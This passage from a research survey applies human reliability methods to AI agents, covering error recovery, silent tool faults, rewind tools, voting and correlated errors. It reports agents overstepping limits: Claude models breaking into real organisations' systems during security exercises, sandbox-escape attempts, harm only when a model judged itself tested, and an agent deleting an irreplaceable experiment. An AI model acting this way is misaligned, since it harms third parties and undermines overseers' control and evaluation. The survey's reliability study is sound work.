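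Wang and colleagues sampled only failed runs and recorded only faults that led to the failure, so their count would almost never include an error that an agent had fully repaired. This weakens the finding that no response worked. Agents did repair some errors. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of these runs, and in 11 of those 88 the marked mistake came before the fault Claude picked. In most of the 11, the agents had repaired the marked mistake and then failed for another reason. The sample therefore cannot be used to estimate r.

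Another reason for caution is that no person checked Claude's annotations, although its choice fell within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. The systems are also older than today's agents, and the agents did not cause some of the failures. In 26 of the collection's 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

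### After the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs, including successful ones, on software repair, command-line work and biological data analysis. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements.

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the mistake. Agents that noticed had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

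These figures put F at about 0.7, but it varied with the type of work. After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of software tasks (F = 0.28) and 19% of command-line tasks (F = 0.81). The software agents' reasoning overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases, but failing tests and error messages exposed it. The command-line agents usually noticed the mistake but had less feedback on whether a fix had worked. In HRA terms, the recovery factor was mostly in the environment, like the flow reading that exposes a closed valve.

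Rahman and colleagues call their results on recovery and noticing directional, because they come from smaller samples than their other findings. The results also leave out about 43% of the failed runs, in which no single mistake was decisive. A mistake counted only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and took the task off any path that could still solve it. A looser definition would include small slips and give a higher recovery rate.

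Errors came in clusters. In software work, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In command-line work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering probably comes from hard tasks on which agents err throughout.

A correct step after a wrong one does not necessarily repair the error, so these figures should not be read as repair rates of about 60% and 42% per step. In 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step was correct when judged by itself, as can happen when an agent accurately summarizes a wrong result.

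### Loud and silent errors

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults to test what agents notice. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares, and most trials included one faulty tool call. Three kinds of fault were loud, meaning the agent received an error message because the tool timed out, had disappeared, or rejected a parameter name. The fourth was silent, meaning the tool returned a plausible wrong answer, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. Another language model, which was not told which trials had faults, judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

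Agents flagged 91.3% of the loud faults and 58.8% of the silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials when the call had worked properly. If false alarms were equally common after silent faults, the faults themselves prompted a report only about 44% of the time, since 0.268 + 0.732 × 0.44 = 0.59.

Silent faults can make up much of the risk even when they are rare. If one tool fault in ten is silent, miss rates of 8.7% for loud faults and 41.2% for silent ones would make silent faults about a third of all the faults agents miss. Airline crews have a similar weakness, as they caught far more errors with visible results than skipped checks.

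Flagging a fault did not guarantee a repair. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it left the files, bookings and accounts in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, a renamed parameter or a silent fault, the match rate was about 60%, which is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. But when an agent only reads a wrong value, the main harm is that it passes the value on to the user, which this measure cannot detect.

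Using reasoning models did not help, and neither did telling models to check their results. Reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but did not recover more often. When Kraishan told one pair of models to check every result against what they expected, the share of silent faults they flagged went from 60.6% to 59.6%. All six models were smaller or older than today's leading ones, so newer models might respond differently.

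### Stronger models on longer tasks

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, tested six agents on long desktop tasks, including some running GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They replayed each of 619 failed runs to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake that caused the failure. An agent then took over without being told that anything was wrong. Even with the best combination of agent and starting point, the agent noticed the mistake only 44.0% of the time. At most 25.5% of the tasks succeeded in any of three attempts.

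Most of these mistakes had no visible sign when the agents made them. The median mistake became visible 17 steps later, and an agent could see only the 20 most recent screenshots, so by then the original evidence was often about to drop out of view. Being good at ordinary tasks did not make an agent good at noticing its own mistakes. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the tasks in a related benchmark from a clean start, but noticed at most 18.5% of the mistakes in its own failed runs.

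Every starting point came from a failed run, so the sample leaves out mistakes that agents caught in time, and the results probably understate how often agents notice errors in ordinary work. Hu and colleagues also trained a smaller model on about 8,600 examples of recovery from real mistakes, and the share of errors it noticed rose from 19.9% to 35.2%.

The newest models recover well when an error is obvious. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 14 agents into an online survival game for seven hours, including agents running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Every agent that ran out of food found more, and every agent that tried to build on an invalid site eventually found a valid one. All but one of the agents that ran short of materials or lost a fight later completed an item or won a fight. Some needed many attempts, and the game rejected 468 building sites chosen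 by one agent.

The agents did less well when nothing alerted them to an omission. The game's guide explains on a single page how to build a house and fit a lock to its door. Five agents built all 37 pieces of the house, but only three fitted the lock, which takes two units of wood and one of stone. The other two, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, moved on when the counter reached 37 of 37. Each model played only once, and the game allowed unlimited retries, so these results do not show how often an agent would recover before an error did lasting harm.

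### Undoing an agent's own work

An agent that has noticed a mistake still has to remove its effects. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a command for returning to an earlier point in a run. The software restores the workspace files and the agent's context, which is the text the agent works from, and adds a note the agent has written about what went wrong.

Zhuang and colleagues tested an agent running GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks. It succeeded 62.2% of the time without a rewind command and 87.8% with one. They also had agents pick up from 50 runs that had got stuck. Agents that could rewind finished 15 of them, compared with 4 for agents that could only continue.

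In one task, an agent had to preserve six deliberately broken test files, but it ran a program in the wrong mode and overwrote them with valid ones. It had no rewind command, so it made new broken files, but these did not match the originals and it failed the task. Another agent made the same mistake but had a rewind command. It went back to just before the mistake, kept its earlier repairs and succeeded.

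Partial rewinding can be worse than none. When the software restored the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, because the agent no longer remembered changes that were still in the files. Without the note, success was 51.2%. The note probably matters because many errors lie in the plan. Claude judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied. In 56, the plan, the task description or a stopping rule was at fault, and a restored agent would have followed it again.

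The 82 tasks suit this method. After each failed submission, the test environment described the first requirement the agent had missed, which made errors easy to notice. Many of the tasks also involve operations that are hard to reverse by ordinary means. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks from other researchers, rewinding raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

### Undoing effects in the world

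AgentRewind cannot undo a network request or anything else that happens outside the workspace. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies the problems this causes in business tasks such as renewing a subscription. The payment service makes the charge, but its confirmation gets lost. The agent sees a timeout, just as it would if the charge had never gone through, and trying again may charge the customer twice.

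Two small open models completed 83.5% of the runs without faults. When the confirmation of an action was lost, they correctly finished only 46.7% of the runs they would otherwise have completed. Simple retries caused a duplicate action in 53.3% of trials. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 finished only 21% to 22% with simple retries. Those retries came from the software around the model, which resent the request after any error, so the results reflect that rule as much as the models' judgement.

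The best response depends on when the fault occurs. These are the shares of otherwise successful runs that the two newer models recovered on four of the tasks:

| Response | Fault before the action | Fault partway through | Action done, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Check whether the action happened, then retry if needed | 77% | 26% | 75% |

Checking first did little for half-finished actions, since the agent sometimes could not see what had happened or had no way to repair it. The most effective measure was to have the services recognise and ignore repeated requests, so that agents did not have to notice the problem. When Sah and colleagues did this in all 12 of their test tasks, recovery from lost confirmations rose to 97.2%, with no duplicates.

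An agent can cause harm in a run that counts as a success. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. None were necessary for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible. One agent deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to free disk space, and the run still counted as solved.

Irreversible actions limit how much repair can help. Suppose that, in the three-state model with r at 25%, one error in ten does irreversible harm and sends the run straight from clean to failed. The share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps then drops from 64% to 50%. Even if the agent repaired all the other errors at the next step, the share would reach only about 75%.

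### Which recovery factors have measured values?

An HRA event tree needs the probability that something catches each error. Experimenters could measure this probability for agents facing tool faults and lost confirmations because they planted those faults and knew how many there were. An analyst could enter a 0.09 chance that an agent misses a loud tool fault and a 0.41 chance that it misses a silent one, provided the agent and tools resemble those Kraishan tested. The 97.2% figure for services that ignore repeated requests should apply more easily to other agents, since it depends little on the model.

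The available values for an agent's own mistakes describe whole runs. Rahman and colleagues measured how often a run with a mistake still succeeds, which gives F but not r or b separately. F still matters a great deal if q and b keep their illustrative values of 3% and 5%. An F of 0.28, as in software work, then implies a repair rate of about 13% per step, and 49% of runs have not failed after 100 steps. An F of 0.81, as in command-line work, implies a repair rate of about 1% per step, and only 17% of runs have not failed by then.

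The three-state model also assumes that an agent's chance of repairing an error at each step stays the same as the error gets older. Hu and colleagues come closest to testing this, with agents that took over at six points from 0 to 25 steps after the error. But they measured whether the agent noticed the error and finished the task, not its chance of repairing the error at each step. The assumption is doubtful for an agent that can see only its last 20 screenshots. Researchers could test it by planting errors at known steps in runs that were going well, then counting the steps until the agent repaired the error or the run failed. About 400 planted errors of one kind would be enough to measure a repair probability near 50% to within five percentage points.

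## Which conditions change an agent's error rate, and can they be tabulated?

A figure such as the 0.41 chance of missing a silent tool fault holds only under conditions like those in which Kraishan measured it. To cover other conditions, an analyst would need a table of performance shaping factors for agents. The table would have to list the conditions that matter, give each one a value, and stay correct long enough to be useful.

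### Which human factors have a counterpart?

| Usual factor | Nearest counterpart for an agent | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | Pressure from a user | Weak |
| Time available | A limit on steps, minutes or the amount of text processed | Close, since both can run out |
| Fatigue | A long history in the model's context | Partial, since deleting the history removes it |
| Training and experience | The training of the model | Partial, since most agents learn nothing between runs |
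| Procedures | The written instructions | Close |
| Displays | The format in which tools return data | Close |
| Complexity | The number of steps that depend on one another | Close |

THERP's stress multiplier, which applies to nearly every step, is hard to carry over to agents. An agent has no body to react to an emergency, and there is no reason to expect it to make two or five times as many errors in one. Pressure from users can still affect an agent. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an email agent that repeatedly refused a request, then gave in after sustained emotional pressure.

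Training also works differently for agents. THERP treats novices separately, but an agent doesn't gain experience from one run to the next. Its skill changes when the developer releases a new model, and the change affects every deployment at once. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares the design of training rewards with the way managers motivate workers, which is about the closest equivalent agents have to SPAR-H's factor for work processes.

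The human tables don't properly cover four conditions that affect agents: the wording of the request, the length of the context, faults in the agent's tools, and the version of the model. A trained operator does the same thing whether told to shut a valve or close it, but an agent may not. Risk assessments give broken equipment its own failure probability, but an agent observes its surroundings only through its tools, so a tool fault also changes the agent's chance of error.

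### Reworded requests and broken tools

Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured several of these conditions in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA supplied 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench's airline customer service tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or pays refunds under set rules. The study used 26 of these 50 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

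Each agent attempted each task five times under ordinary conditions. Rabanser and colleagues then changed one condition at a time:

- GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals.
- Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, usually a timeout or an error message.
- Tools returned the same data in a different format, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM" and the fields had new names.

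The score for each condition is the success rate under that condition divided by the ordinary success rate, capped at 1. With tool faults or changed formats, most models scored close to 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. Rewording lowered scores more, and its effect varied widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers think this is because τ-bench allows only a few valid actions, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can start the agent on a different search.

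The comparison probably makes agents look better at handling faults than they are. In the published code, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls reach the agent with a lasting fault. In a task with ten calls, the agent would meet at least one such fault 19% of the time, compared with 89% if the software did not retry. About nine in ten of the faults were also loud, and agents notice loud faults far more often than silent ones.

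The reworded requests were not always equivalent to the originals. One question asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version named France and Paris, which did part of the agent's work for it. Other versions may have lost details that the agent needed, and the study describes no human check of the rewordings.

The scores also can't go straight into a HEART-style table, because they compare success rates and HEART multiplies error rates. If rewording gives two agents the same score of 0.9, an agent that normally succeeds 90% of the time drops to 81%, so its error rate nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. An agent that normally succeeds 50% of the time drops to 45%, so its error rate rises by only a tenth, from 50% to 55%.

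### What improved in 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues found that success rates rose steadily over the period while consistency, the tendency to get the same result on repeated runs of a task, barely improved. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. With so few runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time still averages 0.2. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

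Low consistency makes a table harder to write. If an agent always fails the same 40% of tasks, an analyst can look for what those tasks have in common and add a table row for it, but if the agent fails every task 40% of the time, no description of the task will separate the successes from the failures.

Calibration, the match between the confidence an agent states after a task and how often it is right, improved more. Every model remained severely overconfident on τ-bench, though, and only the newer Claude models showed modest improvement there. On GAIA, newer models stated more accurate confidence on average but were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

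Newer models also broke the airline's rules much less often. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation for every model. These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement of what counted as a violation.

### How failures change as tasks lengthen

Wang, Bai and colleagues built HORIZON, a set of tests that lengthens tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks. They collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, command lines, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Success fell as tasks grew, often sharply after the first few extensions. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and then 7% at successive lengths, and Claude's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and then 4%.

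If each extension had added one more piece as hard as the first, p^N would give 86%, 79% and 74% for GPT-5-mini. But the agent had no chance to recover in the robot test, because it wrote a complete plan in advance and the simulator carried it out without showing the agent the results. This may also be why planning errors made up 95% of the failures on those tasks.

The study concludes that the mix of failures shifts with length, with planning errors and lost information coming to dominate. This is plausible, but the published counts group failures by type of work and by model, not by length, so they don't show the shift. The study also names forgetting an instruction still in the context as a main cause, yet this accounts for less than 5% of either model's failures. A language model assigned the causes. It agreed closely with one human expert on 40 failed runs, but two experts labelling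 the same runs agreed only moderately with each other (0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The two models failed in different ways. On command-line tasks, 58% of GPT-5-mini's failures were planning errors and 25% came from running out of memory for earlier information. Claude's most common problems were unexpected conditions in the environment (44%) and misread or ambiguous instructions (23%). (One of the study's charts labels the models GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their predecessors.) A table that gave both models the same penalty for a long history would probably be wrong for at least one of them.

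### A situation that invites the wrong decision

These experiments change one condition at a time, but ATHEANA's error-forcing contexts combine several. Incidents in 2026 show how conditions can combine for agents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security exercises in which Claude models were supposed to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text, but broke into real organisations' systems instead. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and published a fuller analysis in September.

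Several things had gone wrong at once. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems the exercise covered. The intended route had also failed in several cases. One target shut down automatically after 24 hours. In another exercise, the model accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task. The command for giving up did not work, and the model tried seven more times.

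The models made different errors of judgement:

- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It wrote that the site was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network.
- An internal research model ran tests to find out whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It stopped much later, after recognising a real company's name.
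- Claude Mythos 5 treated signs of the real internet as proof of an elaborate simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, its written reasoning had said so for about 1%.

Control-room crews explain away evidence in much the same way after a misdiagnosis.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, it put more of the blame on the models, citing biased reasoning and a reckless drive to finish the task. ATHEANA can represent both views because it assigns one probability to the context and another to the error within that context.

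An agent's error rate across all runs can be very different from its error rate in a specific context. The July review covered 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, involved break-ins. To estimate the error rate in the specific context, the researchers restarted Opus 4.7 from the point where it had found the real company, changing one piece of information at a time.

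| Information added | Reruns that acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the model had no permission made a large difference. Most of the remaining 23% only read pages or data. An analyst would probably have guessed that realism was the main shaping factor, because it came up so often in the models' reasoning. The reruns start late in a run that had already gone wrong, so 69% is not the chance that a fresh run would end the same way.

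The timing of an instruction also mattered. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in its context, the model stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% after one more turn of the model's own work and to 40% after three. Without a reminder, the model never stopped.

### Would a table of multipliers hold?

A HEART-style table assumes that each condition has the same maximum effect on every kind of task and that the effects multiply. Rabanser and colleagues never changed two conditions together, so their results can't show whether the effects multiply. But rewording hurt more on GAIA than on τ-bench, which contradicts the first assumption. The reminder's effect on Mythos 5 depended on how much had happened since it was given, so instructions and context length can't have separate multipliers.

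A multiplier for the model has the same problem. Anthropic built simulations based on the incidents and tested eight models in them. In one simulation, the agent could solve a security exercise only by going outside its permitted scope. In another, it could not finish an ordinary coding task without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox, the walled-off environment it worked in.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful act, security exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
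|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did harm about four times as often as Opus 4.6 in the security exercise, but the two models tried to leave the sandbox about equally often. Mythos 5.1 matched Opus 5 in one simulation and did far better in the other. No single multiplier per model could reproduce both columns. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work. Anthropic is wary of using them to rank the models precisely.

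The values would also go out of date quickly. Analysts still use THERP tables from 1983, because people read dials much as they did then. Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, and by September Anthropic was reporting results for five later models. Error rates don't necessarily fall with each release, as the 82% for Mythos 5 shows. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an update can change how reliably an agent behaves without changing its average success rate, and that even a small prompt change can alter its behaviour. An entry would therefore have to name the model, the prompt and the surrounding software, and would expire when any of them changed.

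An analyst can measure an agent's error rate again. The Princeton study used about 1,900 ordinary and reworded runs per model. At its limits of ten minutes for a GAIA task and five for a τ-bench task, these would take at most about 300 hours if run one after another, and less in parallel. By comparison, the Halden study needed 14 licensed crews and a full-scale simulator to cover four accidents.

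Agent runs are also cheap enough to test whether the effects of different conditions multiply, which is hardly feasible with human crews. Suppose an agent fails 10% of tasks normally, 20% with a long history and 15% with a reworded request. With both conditions, it should fail 30% of the time if the effects multiply and 25% if they add. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level takes about 7,400 runs, split evenly among the four combinations. An analyst could reuse the list of conditions and the test tasks for each new release and measure the error rates again.

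*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) notes that tests before deployment estimate reliability only for inputs like those tested, so a new kind of request needs new tests. Being tested can also change an agent's error rate. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only in runs where they had correctly written that the environment was a simulation. Those runs can't show how often the models would do harm if they believed the systems were real, or if they wrongly believed that real systems were simulated.

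## Do second checks, voting and checklists work for agents as they do for crews?

Anyone using an AI agent can get a second answer by running the model again, whereas an airline has to pay for a second pilot on every flight. A program can also take a vote among several runs and pass on the winning answer. As with a second operator in THERP, the benefit depends on whether the checker tends to fail on the same cases as the first attempt.

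### Voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. By the p^N formula, a single attempt would almost certainly go wrong within the first 5,000 moves.

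They therefore gave each move to a separate call of the model. Each call received the rules, a two-sentence strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. A program then did the following for every move:

1. It asked the model for the move several times, and no call saw the others' answers.
2. It discarded any answer that ran too long or broke the required format.
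3. It counted identical answers and kept asking until one answer led every other by k votes.
4. It passed the winning position on to the next call.

Let p be the chance that one call is right. In the worst case all the wrong answers are identical, so the vote is a race between two candidates, and the wrong one wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))^k)

If one call in 100 is wrong, requiring a two-vote lead lets through about one wrong move in every 9,800, and a three-vote lead about one in 970,000. The table applies the formula to the whole puzzle.

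| Lead required (k) | Chance of no wrong move if a call errs 1 time in 100 | Chance of no wrong move if a call errs 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

If voting on each step continues until one answer leads by k votes, and each call is right with probability p, a step takes about k ÷ (2p − 1) calls, which is barely more than k when errors are rare. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s × ln(s). If one call in 1,000 is wrong, a task a thousand times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Voting helps only when p is above one half. If p is 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a right answer from 40% to 23%.

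For voting to work, the steps also have to be small. If a model call gets 1% of moves wrong and has to write out 500 moves at once, it gets the whole answer right about once in 150 attempts, so each correct vote takes about 150 long answers.

With a lead of three, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The information needed for each move fits in a short prompt, and each move has one right answer that a program can compare exactly. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could estimate p beforehand and use it to choose k. Wrong answers also did no harm, since the system made no move until the vote ended.

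Few agent jobs are like this. Two good summaries of a document will not match word for word, and agents can vote on a payment only before it is made. Meyerson and colleagues also gave the model the strategy, so they tested whether it could carry out a plan, not find one. In a smaller experiment, agents voted on how to divide up a multiplication problem as well as on the answers, and the system correctly multiplied two six-digit numbers about 95% of the time.

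### Copies of one model

The formula assumes that a second call is no more likely to err on a move the first call got wrong. To check this, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves and found none that it got wrong both times. With about ten errors per run, this result rules out THERP's high level of dependence fairly well, but moderate dependence would still produce no repeated errors about one time in five.

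Some errors did cluster in the full run. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected, though discarding long and badly formatted answers removed many of these cases. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and chose an illegal move. It wrote down the resulting position in two different ways, so the wrong votes split between two candidates.

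On a task this long, even weak dependence between votes can make failure likely. At THERP's low dependence level, an error with probability 0.001 on the first vote would recur on each of the next two with probability 0.051. If the wrong answers also matched, about 2.6 moves in a million would go wrong, and the chance of a perfect run would fall from 99.9% to about 7%. The run succeeded, so dependence was probably weaker than that on nearly every move.

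Voting fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (2026) reports that the same ahead-by-three vote did not work on Checkers Jumping, another puzzle with a known solution, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer at the hard steps. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), a test of how well models check mathematical reasoning, majority voting cut one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores on altered items from 76.3% to 32.0%. The model consistently applied a wrong rule, so voting removed its occasional right answers. Voting improved another model's results after further training taught it a better rule.

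*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured the problem more widely, using 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models that were checking facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and common misconceptions. When one model voted three times, the majority was hardly better than a single vote. Asking the same model again on such judgements is close to what THERP calls complete dependence.

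### Do different models make different mistakes?

A panel of different models should do better, as two pilots with different training should, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions in two public collections. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection and 42% in the other, compared with 33% and 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

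Li and Hai instead assumed that a hidden score determines a model's vote on each case, and estimated the correlation between two models' scores. The table gives both sets of results as d, the degree of dependence in THERP's formula.

| Comparison | Measurement | Approximate d | Nearest THERP levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model asked again (Li and Hai) | Median hidden correlation 1.00 | Close to 1 | Complete |
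| Open models from different families (Li and Hai) | Average hidden correlation about 0.6 | 0.37 if each errs 20% of the time, 0.18 if each errs 1% | Moderate to high |
| Same wrong option, first collection (Kim and colleagues) | 60%, against 33% by chance | 0.40 | Moderate to high |
| Same wrong option, second collection (Kim and colleagues) | 42%, against 13% by chance | 0.34 | Moderate to high |

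The figures from Kim and colleagues show how often two wrong answers agree, which determines whether wrong votes accumulate on the same answer. They do not show how often a second model errs when the first one does. The conversion for Li and Hai depends on the error rate, because the same hidden correlation produces fewer shared errors when errors are rare. Their measurements come mostly from tasks where models often err, so the 0.18 is an extrapolation.

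Dependence of this size limits what a vote can achieve. By Li and Hai's formula, if each model is wrong 20% of the time and the hidden correlation is 0.6, a majority vote of infinitely many models is still wrong about 14% of the time. They gained more by choosing how many approvals to require. Adjusting that number to the relative harm of accepting a bad case and rejecting a good one cut the average loss by 13% compared with a simple majority, and allowing for dependence cut it by another 3%.

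Even these correlations understate how often every model fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model was wrong on 17 of them (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2.3%. Voting can't choose an answer that no model gave, so it could not exceed 94.8% accuracy on the 330 problems. The 5.2% resembles the minimum that nuclear analysts set for joint human error probabilities, except that Chen measured it. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%), and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

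A panel often does worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always select the right answer. In *SLMJury* (2026), where models judged other models' answers, the best panel of three scored 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge.

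*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an analysis in the style of a nuclear risk assessment. Three models read the official hazard codes for chemicals from saved web pages. On substances with several codes, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one made 7 in 69 and the worst made 30 in 70. A majority vote of the three made one error in 70. Voting therefore protects against relying on a poor model, but using the best model alone is better if it is known which one that is. The evidence is thin because the runs covered only seven substances with several codes.

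They also allowed the voter itself to fail:

system failure = V + (1 − V) × (probability that at least two models fail)

V is the chance that the program combining the votes makes a mistake. Adding more models cannot bring the failure rate below V. If V were 5%, the panel would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

The best evidence for voting comes from a repeat of a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 human programmers write the same missile-defence program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents running 23 models and writing in three programming languages. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests and ran them on a million random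 inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had to read. Even so, the average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three with a majority vote failed on only 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. If failures were independent, a majority vote of three programs with the average failure rate would fail about once in two million inputs, so dependence removed most of the theoretical gain. Cutting failures by two-thirds is still worthwhile when another program costs so little.

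### Tests and fresh evidence

A language model that checks another's work is a dependent checker, just as a colleague is. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a formula for this in teams of agents. A checker that would catch a share q of errors if it were independent catches only q × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance that it shares the cause of the error. Rewritten in terms of missed errors, this is THERP's formula with ρ as the degree of dependence. When ρ is 0.4, a checker that would catch 90% of errors if it were independent catches 54%.

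The source of q also matters. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the ones its partner model typically makes. An analyst should therefore measure the miss rate on the partner's real errors. Miss rates from planted faults, such as Kraishan's, are less certain as entries in an event tree.

Executable tests can check a model's work without sharing its reasoning errors. In the programming experiment, the 200 tests helped reduce 69 attempts to 48 usable programs. But passing 200 random tests shows with 95% confidence only that a program fails on less than about 1.5% of inputs. A program with the average failure rate of 387 in a million would pass all 200 tests 93% of the time. Tests therefore catch common errors more reliably than rare ones. They also lose their independence if the agent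 writes them, because it may build the same misreading of the specification into both the program and the tests.

When no test covers the work, a checker needs evidence that did not come from the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. A second model reading the agent's reports would have found only that the agent was waiting. The company's user directory and message log would have exposed both mistakes.

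Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and judged that, in most of them, one of three controls could have caught the error: an independent judge reading evidence the agents had ignored, a list of requirements fixed at the start, or a fresh check of the agent's beliefs against its surroundings. They judged this after the fact, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports a test of one such control, in which software checked whether an action had already taken effect before repeating it. The agents became more reliable without any change to the model.

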